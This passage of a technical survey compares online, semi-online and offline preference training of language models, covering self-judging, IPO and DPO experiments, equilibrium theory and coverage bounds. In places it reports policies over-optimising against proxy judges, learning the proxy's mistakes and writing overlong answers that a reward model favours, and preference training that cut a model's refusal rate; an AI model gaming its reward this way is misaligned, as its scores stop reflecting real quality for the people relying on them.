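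A weak model may gain nothing from judging itself, but size alone doesn't determine whether self-judging works. SAO lowered the length-controlled win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 21.9% to 20.1%, but raised that of the smaller Gemma-2-2B from 38.1% to 46.2%. SERL raised the win rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 31.6% to 34.4%.

### With and without fresh answers

SAO gained 18 points with Gemma, and SERL gained 7.5 points with Qwen3-8B. The models, prompts and losses all differ, so the larger gain doesn't show that offline training is better. SERL also makes 24 judgements per prompt and trains the judge, while SAO makes one judgement and leaves the judge unchanged. SAO shows that self-judging can produce large gains without sampling new answers during training.

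A second round of SAO gives limited evidence about the benefit of fresher answers. After training on 10,000 pairs, the improved Gemma generated new data and trained on it. Its raw win rate rose from 74% to 86%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 70.3% to 74.1%. A single round with 60,000 pairs from the original model reached 76.0% with length control, so a larger fixed dataset did at least as well on that measure. Testing the effect of SERL's fresh answers would require comparing it with a version that trains on four stored answers per prompt from the original Qwen3-8B, with the same judge and rewards.

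## Google DeepMind's controlled experiments: the same loss and labels, with fresh or fixed answers

In most of the earlier comparisons, online and offline runs differed in both who wrote the answers and who labelled them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), largely removed the difference in labelling. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training and started both from the same labelled pairs.

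It isn't obvious that online training should help under these conditions, because its judge learns about preferences only from the stored pairs, and the policy's new answers contain no information about what people like. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. Any advantage must therefore come from real training not meeting these assumptions.

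### One set of labels, two ways to use it

Tang and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "golden" preference model, a design they took from Leo Gao and colleagues' earlier work on reward models. All the models belonged to Google's T5 family. The experiment went as follows:

1. An 11-billion-parameter model learns to predict human choices from a public dataset of comparisons. This is the golden model.
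2. The golden model relabels every pair in the dataset.
3. For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy trains directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, a "proxy" preference model of the same size as the policy first learns from the relabelled pairs. The policy then writes two new answers to each prompt, the proxy picks the winner, and the policy takes a step on the IPO loss.
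5. The golden model compares each trained policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline, a policy trained online with the golden model as its judge.

The four datasets were TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An online run took 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or 128,000 in total.

The labels differ slightly between the two kinds of run. Offline training uses labels from the golden model itself, while online training uses labels from a smaller model that is sometimes wrong. This favours offline training. The tuning did too, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, training lengths and values of $\beta$ offline but used one fixed group of settings online.

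The golden model makes the experiment clean but less realistic, because it always labels a given pair the same way, whereas people disagree with one another. It also evaluated the policies on prompts from the training data, so the results don't show how the policies would do on new prompts.

### Over-optimisation

Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. This makes the runs comparable, because some settings move a policy away from its starting point much faster than others.

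On all four datasets, both online and offline, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. This is *over-optimisation*, in which a policy keeps getting better at its training objective while its answers get worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Online training targets the proxy's preferences. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy became less accurate as the policy's answers moved away from the pairs the proxy had learned from, so the policy presumably learned more and more of the proxy's mistakes. Offline training targets a finite set of pairs, which the policy can fit ever more closely without writing better answers.

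Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness but smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

These plots compare online and offline training at equal KL divergence and don't account for computation. Online training requires a trained proxy, 128,000 generated pairs of answers and a judgement of each pair. The results could have been different if both methods had used the same amount of computation.

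### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations. One was coverage. An online run trains on a greater variety of answers than the stored dataset contains, and that alone might explain its advantage.

To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, together with the proxy's labels. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the two runs make the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, so this run used the same prompts, answers and labels as the online run.

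Shuffling removed most of the benefit. The shuffled runs did little better overall than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. This is the best evidence in the study that freshness matters, because the shuffled and online runs used the same answers and labels. The policy seems to learn more from a pair when it is currently likely to write similar answers. Tang and colleagues mention another possible reason, which is that shuffling moves some of the weak answers from early in the run to the end of training, where they may do harm.

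Slightly shuffled data worked about as well as data in the original order, and performance dropped only with heavier shuffling. So the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy, which is encouraging for semi-online training.

### Better answers don't help

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training suffers because the stored answers are poor. They had the final policy from an online run write both answers to each prompt, and the golden model labelled the pairs. Offline training on this much better data improved the SFT model only slightly, even with 20,000 steps.

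Both answers in such a pair are good, and the label shows only which is better. It doesn't show that either is better than what the SFT model writes now, and the SFT model seldom writes anything like them.

### Good classifiers, worse writers

A policy can also act as a classifier. The difference $h$ between the two log-ratios is positive when the policy ranks the first answer above the second, and the IPO and DPO losses train the policy to rank the answers correctly. The proxy might be a better classifier than an offline policy, which would give online training better guidance.

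The proxy was indeed the better classifier. It agreed with the golden model on 70–90% of its training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%, and it was also clearly more accurate on the new answers from online runs. But the policies that classified more accurately didn't write better answers. Offline policies classified 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies' answers were better. Among the offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate.

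Online training puts little pressure on a policy to become good at classifying stored pairs. As soon as the policy learns to rank one batch of its answers, it starts writing different ones, and these new answers reflect what it has learned.

These results count against improving the policy's own accuracy on stored pairs, but a separate judge may still be useful. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the separate judge explains much of the gap between offline and iterative training. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on the Anthropic dialogues, with labels from a golden reward model. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of semi-online DPO reached 72.7%. They then trained offline on a mixture of the original labels and soft labels from a separate preference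 model that had learned from the same pairs. This reached 68.0%, about half of the semi-online improvement, without any new answers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that suggests why a separate judge helps. When they flipped labels at random, a policy could memorise all the labels, but a preference model built on the same network could not, so a policy seems more able to fit noise. Swamy and colleagues offer a related explanation, that recognising a good answer is often simpler than writing one. A model can then learn to judge from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write, and online training only has to find a policy that scores well with a fairly simple judge.

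A separate judge has to be reasonably accurate, though. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, semi-online DPO's win rate fell to 11%, compared with 38% for offline DPO.

Tang and colleagues always used a judge separate from the policy, so they didn't test self-judging. They did check whether trained policies could rank their own answers by the log-ratio, the implicit reward that DICE uses. The rankings were no better than chance, even after online training. The larger model tested with DICE did much better, so this failure may not apply to larger models. Prompting a model to judge its answers may also work better than using the log-ratio.

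### A simpler loss and larger models

IPO learns from the difference between two answers, which could make it unusually sensitive to stale data. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a loss called Best-of-2, which imitates the winner and ignores the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they tested. On Chatbot Arena, offline training did as well or slightly better.

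With Best-of-2, unlike IPO, offline training on shuffled pairs nearly matched online training, so coverage explains most of the gap. The importance of order under IPO may therefore come partly from the loss. Best-of-2 imitates the better answer, which makes that answer more likely whenever it appears in training, while IPO learns from the contrast between two answers, which can have side effects.

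Larger policies didn't remove the gap between online and offline training either. With the same proxy and policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, it shrank slowly. Training on shuffled online data caught up faster, approaching the online result on two of three datasets. The order of the data may matter less for large models than for the small policies in the main experiments. Even the largest policy is small by current standards, and the trend doesn't show whether the gap would eventually close.

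### Winning answers become less likely

The IPO and DPO losses can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. Tang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the datasets' winning answers fell in every kind of run, and fell furthest in the offline runs, which trained on those answers.

In an online run, the stored winners become less likely because the policy is learning to write better answers than these. In an offline run, the probability they lose must also move to other answers, but no label indicates which ones.

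Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the winner's probability *likelihood displacement* and show that it can be harmless or very harmful. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the winner. But when they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" became much more likely. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst part of training, averaged over ten runs.

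The cause is the similarity between the two answers. As in self-rewarding training, whatever the winner and loser share cancels out, which for "No" and "Never" is their negative meaning. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

This also happens in ordinary training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. Pairs that a model samples from itself can also be very similar, so fresh answers don't rule out displacement. But if an online policy starts to write bad answers, some will soon appear in its training pairs, and the judge can then label them as worse.

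Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the penalty for leaving the reference model. Expanding the IPO loss separates that penalty from the push towards the winner:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = h^2-\frac{h}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

The term $-h/\beta$ pushes the two answers apart, and $h^2$ limits how far. If both answers come from the current policy, the average gradient of $h^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the loss keeps the policy near the reference model. With stored answers, this is only approximately true, and only while the policy is close to the model that wrote them.

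Suppose, as an extreme case, that the log-probability of every stored answer falls by 20. Every $h$ is then 0, and so is the penalty, even though the policy now almost never generates those answers.

Nguyen and colleagues weight each stored pair by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the reference model was. They cap the weights so that a few very large ones don't dominate training. This method reduced over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ was small, but it can't add answers missing from the dataset.

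### Answers close to the starting model

If stale answers are the problem, offline training should do better with answers that the starting model might have written. Tang and colleagues tested this by building datasets from different stages of an online run and labelling them all with the golden model.

| Source of the two answers | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Hard to beat |
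| SFT model and policy after 800 steps | Similar to the original dataset; which was better depended on the task |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Both from the policy after 4,000 steps | Barely better than the SFT model |

The pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 clearly contrast a weaker answer with a stronger one, but this wasn't enough to help. Pairs with one answer from the SFT model did help, because they are nearly on-policy at the start of offline training and so let the policy make at least one good improvement before the data become stale.

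The original dataset did well for the same reason. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on both answers from every pair, which made the stored answers typical of what it would write. A public dataset written by unrelated models doesn't have this advantage, so the gap between online and offline training could be larger in practice. In the SELF-JUDGE runs, the starting model's own answers worked better than the stored pairs, which hints at this.

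### What online IPO converges to

Using fresh answers also changes the policy that IPO is aiming for. Let $\mu$ be whatever wrote the stored answers, and let $p(y \succ \mu)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats one of them. Leaving out the prompt, the best policy for offline IPO is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\mu)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the best response to one fixed opponent. In online training, the opponent is the policy itself, so $\pi^*$ appears on both sides:

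$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\Big)$$

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy with this property is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each player's score is its win rate against the other, minus $\beta$ times its own KL divergence from the reference model, plus $\beta$ times its opponent's. At the equilibrium, neither player can raise its score by changing its own policy. Another policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time only if it is further from the reference model, and with a small $\beta$ its win rate can't be much above half even then.

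On average, the $-h/\beta$ term in each training step raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, while the $h^2$ term provides the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as the self-play update in this game. Self-play is a special case of Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent), an algorithm from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) designed to find the equilibrium.

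A cycle of three answers shows why the opponent matters. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. The reference model gives all three answers equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.1, and most of the stored answers are B.

| | A | B | C | Most successful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 10% | 80% | 10% | Always A, wins 71% |
| Best policy for offline IPO | 88% | 11% | 1% | Always C, wins 73% |
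| Equilibrium of online IPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | None wins more than 50% |

Offline IPO learns to beat the dataset by answering A most of the time, and does so 68% of the time. But a policy that always answers C would easily beat it. In online training, the policy's A answers would start to lose to its occasional C answers, and C would become more likely. With small enough steps, the policy settles at equal probabilities for all three answers. If it were instead trained to convergence on each batch before generating the next, it would keep cycling from A to C to B and back, at least with this $\beta$. Semi-online training with long rounds could therefore behave quite differently from online training when preferences are circular.

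The equilibrium depends on the judge. The judge in Tang and colleagues' online runs was the proxy, so a policy could approach the proxy's equilibrium while its win rate as measured by the golden model fell.

The experiments by Tang and colleagues also contradict a prediction of the theory. A policy at equilibrium is its own best response, so offline IPO on its answers, with the same judge, should lead back to that policy. Yet when they trained offline on a strong online policy's answers, the resulting model was barely better than the SFT model. This may be partly because the online policy had not reached equilibrium, or because the golden model rather than the proxy labelled its answers. The more important reason is probably that no real dataset has the full coverage the IPO proof requires.

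Online DPO generally has a different target from online IPO. Suppose there are only two answers, one wins 80% of the time, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. Online IPO gives the better answer a probability of 57%, and online DPO gives it 80%. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, online DPO has the same target as RLHF and offline DPO. Fresh answers can then help it reach that target, but they don't change the target.

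### IPO-MD: sampling between the policy and the reference model

An online policy can drift towards answers that its judge has never learned to assess. Nash-MD limits this by having the policy compete against a mixture of itself and the reference model. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD brings the same idea to IPO, by drawing both answers in each pair from the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

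With $\lambda = 0$, this is online IPO. With $\lambda = 1$, every answer comes from the fixed reference model, and the policy learns to produce answers that are preferred to that model's. Sampling whole answers from the mixture isn't feasible, so IPO-MD mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online IPO and IPO-MD with four other online methods on news summaries. The policies had 770 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter preference or reward model provided the training signal. PaLM 2 judged the final summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons won by online IPO and IPO-MD.

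| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

In a direct comparison between the two, online IPO won 51.5% of the time, well within the variation between runs, so mixing in the reference model made no measurable difference on this task. The best $\lambda$ was only 0.125, the smaller of the two values that Calandriello and colleagues tried, so the two methods were sampling from similar distributions.

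Calandriello and colleagues take the wins over the other methods as a sign that online IPO and IPO-MD come closer to the equilibrium. But beating four methods doesn't show that no other policy would win, and PaLM 2's preferences may differ from those of the judge used in training. Theory also doesn't explain the lead over Nash-MD, since IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same target under the same settings, although here each used its own tuned value of $\beta$. IPO-MD's updates may be less noisy because it learns from both answers in a pair, while Nash-MD updates on only one.

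## Later comparisons: how fresh the answers must be, and when offline training holds its own

Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiments suggested that a policy can learn from slightly out-of-date answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how old the answers can be. Their training system, built at Meta, uses a copy of the policy to write the answers and refreshes that copy after a chosen number of training steps. Training is online if the copy is refreshed at every step, offline if it is never refreshed, and semi-online for anything in between.

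### Refreshing every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the instruction-following runs, the model answered prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An outside reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. In the maths runs, a program checked final answers against known solutions, and each pair had one correct and one wrong answer.

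The offline runs used the starting model's own answers and the same judge as the online runs, which avoids the confound in most earlier comparisons.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested GRPO, the algorithm behind SERL, which learns from the score of every answer in a group. DPO uses only two of the answers and ignores how far apart their scores are.

| Training | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Math500 | NuminaMath |
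|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 |

The judge was GPT-4-1106 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. (The paper also has results with the two judges exchanged, but its tables disagree about which column belongs to which benchmark. In both columns, online and semi-online DPO score between 58 and 63, and offline DPO scores 38 or 39.)

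Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step on maths, but it made training too unstable to use on instruction following. One likely reason is that the instruction-following runs had only 1,000 prompts, which the policy got through in 32 steps, so waiting 100 steps would have meant about three passes over the same pairs. The maths runs could draw on more than 250,000 problems and had much less need to repeat any.

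Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online training performs about as well as online training. The AlpacaEval results support this, with the run that refreshed every 10 steps scoring within two points of the online run. But on Arena-Hard the same run was seven points behind, well outside the confidence intervals, and only the run that refreshed every five steps did about as well as the online run. However, the five-step run did worse than the ten-step run on AlpacaEval, so differences of a few points may just be variation between runs.

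Whether GRPO or online DPO does better also depends on the benchmark. Online DPO led by eight points on AlpacaEval, GRPO led by four on Arena-Hard, and the two were about equal on maths. DPO uses less memory because each update handles only two answers per prompt. Training DPO on every combination of a correct and a wrong answer made no real difference on maths.

Semi-online training also lets a separate group of processors generate answers while training continues, because the answers don't depend on the latest update between refreshes. This helps more when refreshes are further apart, especially with large models that are slow to generate text.

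### What else differed between the runs

The 30-point gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval probably overstates the value of freshness alone. The offline run had one pair for each of its 1,000 prompts. An online run of the full 1,500 steps makes about 47 passes over the prompts and gets new pairs each time, about 47,000 in total. An offline run with many more prompts might have done better.

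The reference model is another possible difference. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it together with the model that writes the answers. The KL penalty then covers only the movement since the last refresh, so the policy can drift much further than an offline policy with the same $\beta$. If the reference is refreshed at every step, $h$ is 0 at each update and nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Yet keeping the reference fixed could be worse. In online maths training, it made answer length collapse and led to lower held-out scores.

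An 83% win rate over GPT-4 Turbo also doesn't show that the trained model is better, because the reward model favoured long answers and the policy learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalised score to limit this effect. The same instruction-following run lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on maths and WildChat prompts together avoided this drop and scored 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, but it also used fifty times as many WildChat prompts.

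### A separate judge in place of fresh answers

In the preference distillation work mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of iterative training to its separate preference model. Their offline method, DP3O (Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization), uses such a model without generating any answers.

DP3O applies the soft loss from the OSP experiments to the stored pairs. If $\hat q$ is the preference model's probability that a pair's labelled winner really is better, the label is

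$$p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat q$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair on which the preference model is 60% confident gets a label of 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. DP3O took 1.55 hours, three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67, and ordinary DPO took 0.92. But the gap between DP3O's and iterative DPO's win rates depended on the opponent. Against the starting model they were almost level, with DP3O winning 82.7% of comparisons and iterative DPO winning 84.3%. Against the dataset's preferred answers, DP3O won 53.2% and iterative DPO won 61.1%.

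The soft labels have to carry information about each pair. Softening every label by the same amount lowered DPO's average win rate from 63.3% to 54.7%. Probabilities from a policy trained with DPO were also less useful than those from the separate preference model. With larger models on UltraFeedback, DP3O's advantage over DPO was small. With Mistral-7B, DP3O's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the rates were 19.3% and 18.2%.

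A separate judge can't be the whole explanation, and Zhang and colleagues accept that fresh answers probably matter too. In the Meta experiments, a separate reward model labelled the offline pairs as well, yet offline DPO still performed much worse. Those labels were hard, so soft labels might have narrowed the gap.

The most informative test would be to have the preference model label a fixed set of the starting model's answers to every prompt. The first round of iterative DPO came close, but it used only a third of the prompts, and the resulting policy won just 53% of comparisons with the starting model. By the third round, when training had covered all the prompts, iterative DPO was ahead of every offline method. The later rounds added both new prompts and fresher answers, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

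### Offline ahead of online in Danish

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found a case where offline DPO did better. They trained models in several European languages without collecting preferences in each one. In their main method, which is offline, the model writes 64 answers to each prompt, and an outside reward model trained on preferences only in English scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner, and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score becomes the loser.

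One study compared offline and online DPO using EuroLLM-9B and a set of Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept that gain. Online DPO's average score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's and varied more. The researchers suggest that an online policy amplifies the reward model's biases because it keeps training on that model's scores for the policy's own changing answers.

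This can't be a general rule about outside reward models, since the Meta runs used one and online training won easily. The results may differ because the Danish tasks mostly measure skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, which preference training barely changes, whereas AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard favour better-written answers. Online training against a reward model also harmed maths performance in the Meta runs, so CROCO's result may reflect what such training improves more than how fresh the answers were.

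The online version also formed its pairs from only 16 answers per prompt, instead of 64, to save computation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online pairs had less contrast. The comparison covered one model and one language and found only small effects, which makes it weak evidence against online training. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott themselves call it only suggestive.

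The CROCO experiments also tested whose answers to use in offline training. In the multilingual runs, EuroLLM-9B gained an average of about 0.4 points across seven languages when it trained on its own answers, and about 0.2 when it trained on answers from aya-3B. CROCO presents this as a sharp contrast, but the difference is small and may partly reflect that aya-3B is a weaker model.

### Offline ahead of online with a weak teacher

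Offline training had a larger advantage when the judge was weak. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models on 30% of a preference dataset and used them to label the rest for a larger model. Their loss multiplies each pair's contribution by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the small model's confidence in its choice, so pairs with $p$ near 0.5 count for little. Offline training with these weighted labels often worked better than training with human labels on the same pairs.

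They then tried the method online, with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and a 500-million-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. Each score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's.

| Training | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, weak teacher | 61.3 or 73.3 | 56.6 or 62.7 |
| Online, weak teacher | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Online, ready-made reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |

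The offline row has two values because the paper's tables give different results. The lower values, from the direct comparison, match those for a different model, OPT-13B, so they may be a copying error. Offline training is ahead whichever values are used, and on TL;DR the online policy ended up worse than the SFT model.

Here the teacher was the same in both settings and only the answers changed. Afzali and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher had learned from stored pairs and couldn't reliably judge the policy's new answers, which looked quite different from the stored ones. Even on the stored pairs, a teacher of this size agreed with human labels only about 63% of the time.

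In the last row, online training gave the best results when it used a ready-made reward model the same size as the teacher, so online training in itself wasn't the problem. The reward model had probably been trained on more suitable data, though it may also have shared more preferences with the model that scored the results.

Online DPO similarly lost its advantage in the OAIF experiments when the judge was weak. Stored answers are safer when the judge is reliable on them but unreliable on new ones.

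### How fresh answers improve coverage

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically what online training can gain when the judge is good. They study a semi-online version of DPO that uses a new batch of answers in each round.

The central idea is *coverage*, or how well the answers in the data represent those that the ideal policy would choose between. Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of writing the best answer to a prompt on each attempt. About 2% of pairs will contain that answer, so 1,000 pairs include about 20 useful comparisons. If the first round of training raises the chance to 20%, about 360 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain it, which makes the second batch much more informative than the first.

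To make this precise, Kim and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and assume that the policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of the features of answers sampled from $\pi$. The coverage number is the smallest $C$ for which $V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)$, meaning that the features of answers from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ have at most $C$ times the variance of those from $\pi$ in any direction. A large $C$ means poor coverage. The results use the largest $C$ over all policies $\pi$ within a given distance of $\pi^*$.

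They also assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the policy can represent the ideal policy, and that the judge's labels follow the true preferences. With these assumptions, and leaving out constants:

- Any method that learns only from the starting model's answers needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$.
- On-policy DPO needs about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided that each batch is large enough compared with $C$.

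With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline figure is 100,000 comparisons and the online figure is about 2,300. Each online round brings the policy closer to the ideal, so the next batch has better coverage and reduces the error further.

The fast rate can't continue indefinitely because labels are random. Even with perfect coverage, estimating a preference to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The theory explains how online training overcomes poor coverage, but once it has, statistical noise limits the rate.

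Kim and colleagues also design a sampling method that chooses informative pairs in advance and reaches the target in two rounds, so good coverage doesn't always require many rounds. In principle, a carefully chosen dataset can replace much of the repeated sampling. The offline result also describes a worst case, in which the starting model seldom writes the answers that matter.

The assumption about the judge is the least realistic. It didn't hold for Afzali and colleagues' weak teacher, and fresh answers made results worse in that case. Coverage also doesn't explain why shuffling the data removed most of the benefit in the Google DeepMind experiments, since a shuffled dataset covers the same answers.

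### When the models can't represent the ideal

Kim and colleagues assume that the policy model can represent the ideal policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study cases where it can't, or where the reward model can't represent the true reward. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare policies by their true expected reward minus the usual KL penalty.

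| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, online or offline | Either can win |

When the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, RLHF loses information in fitting the reward model, a step that DPO skips. When the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict people's choices, and that policy may not give the best answers. Shi and colleagues show that fresh answers don't always fix this problem, even with a sampling method designed to bring online DPO closer to RLHF's objective.

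Online DPO can do better than RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way. For example, suppose people like answers of about 300 words, but both models can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the starting model writes short answers, RLHF and offline DPO both learn that longer is better and overshoot. Online DPO also trains on pairs of overlong answers, where the shorter one wins, so it can correct the overshoot.

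This advantage depends on where the labels come from. In the theory, online DPO gets true human preferences for its new answers, while RLHF's reward model learns only from the starting model's answers. A judge that had learned only from short answers would keep choosing the longer answer.

Shi and colleagues checked the predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). When they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, RLHF did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model and let the whole policy learn. The experiment is small, but both results agree with the table.

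### Why judging may be easier than writing

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if the reward model and the policy are both capable enough, because even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. The reward model gives a finished answer one number, but the policy has to choose every token, and the right probability for each token depends on what the reference model is likely to write afterwards.

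Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token answers, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can fall to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't fall below about $d/n$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 50, the reward model's figure is roughly a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. However, the method that achieves the lower error may be impractical to compute. The guarantee for the practical alternative is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO in the range where the limit on DPO applies.

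This supports Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is often simpler than writing. Once a judge has been learned from the stored preferences, online training only has to consider policies that would be best according to some simple judge, which are far fewer than all possible policies. DPO searches all possible policies, including many that fit the stored preferences but produce poor text. Online training can therefore help without adding information about what people like, because it uses computation to find a policy that matches a judge already learned from the data.

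Afzali and colleagues' experiments with small teachers give direct evidence for the first step. They trained the same models on the same labels in two ways. Models trained to output a score agreed with human preferences 64.8% of the time on average, while models trained as policies with DPO and then used as judges through their log-ratios agreed only 53.8% of the time. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding in the DP3O work that a policy could memorise random labels while a preference model could not.

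But a model that has learned to judge stored pairs may still be unable to judge whatever a policy writes. Afzali and colleagues' weak teacher judged stored pairs well enough for offline training but failed on the policy's new answers. How hard judging is compared with writing also depends on the subject. Checking whether a summary mentions the main events of a story is easy, but finding a subtle error in a proof can be as hard as writing a correct one.

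### When the judge and the writer are the same model

The argument compares two tasks, so it can apply even when one network does both. Picking "A" or "B" can be simpler than writing either answer. SELF-JUDGE fits this description, since its judge was at least as accurate as a conventional reward model. DICE's judge is the policy's own log-ratio, which is as complicated as the policy, so the argument gives no reason to expect DICE to work. DICE still improved its models for two rounds, so self-labelled answers must be able to help in other ways.

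The argument also depends on the judge being fairly stable, as a frozen judge is. A judge that shares the policy's weights may become less accurate, as happened in some of the self-rewarding runs.

As with SAO, a model may also make the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. A separate judge can make mistakes too, but they are less likely to be the same as the writer's.

If this is right, self-judging should help most with qualities that are easy to recognise but harder to produce consistently, such as clear organisation or covering every part of a question. It should help least with facts and calculations, where judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as writing it. The first self-rewarding model and the Gemma model trained with SAO both followed this pattern, with large gains on AlpacaEval and lower scores on school maths.

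## When the judge's errors feed back into training

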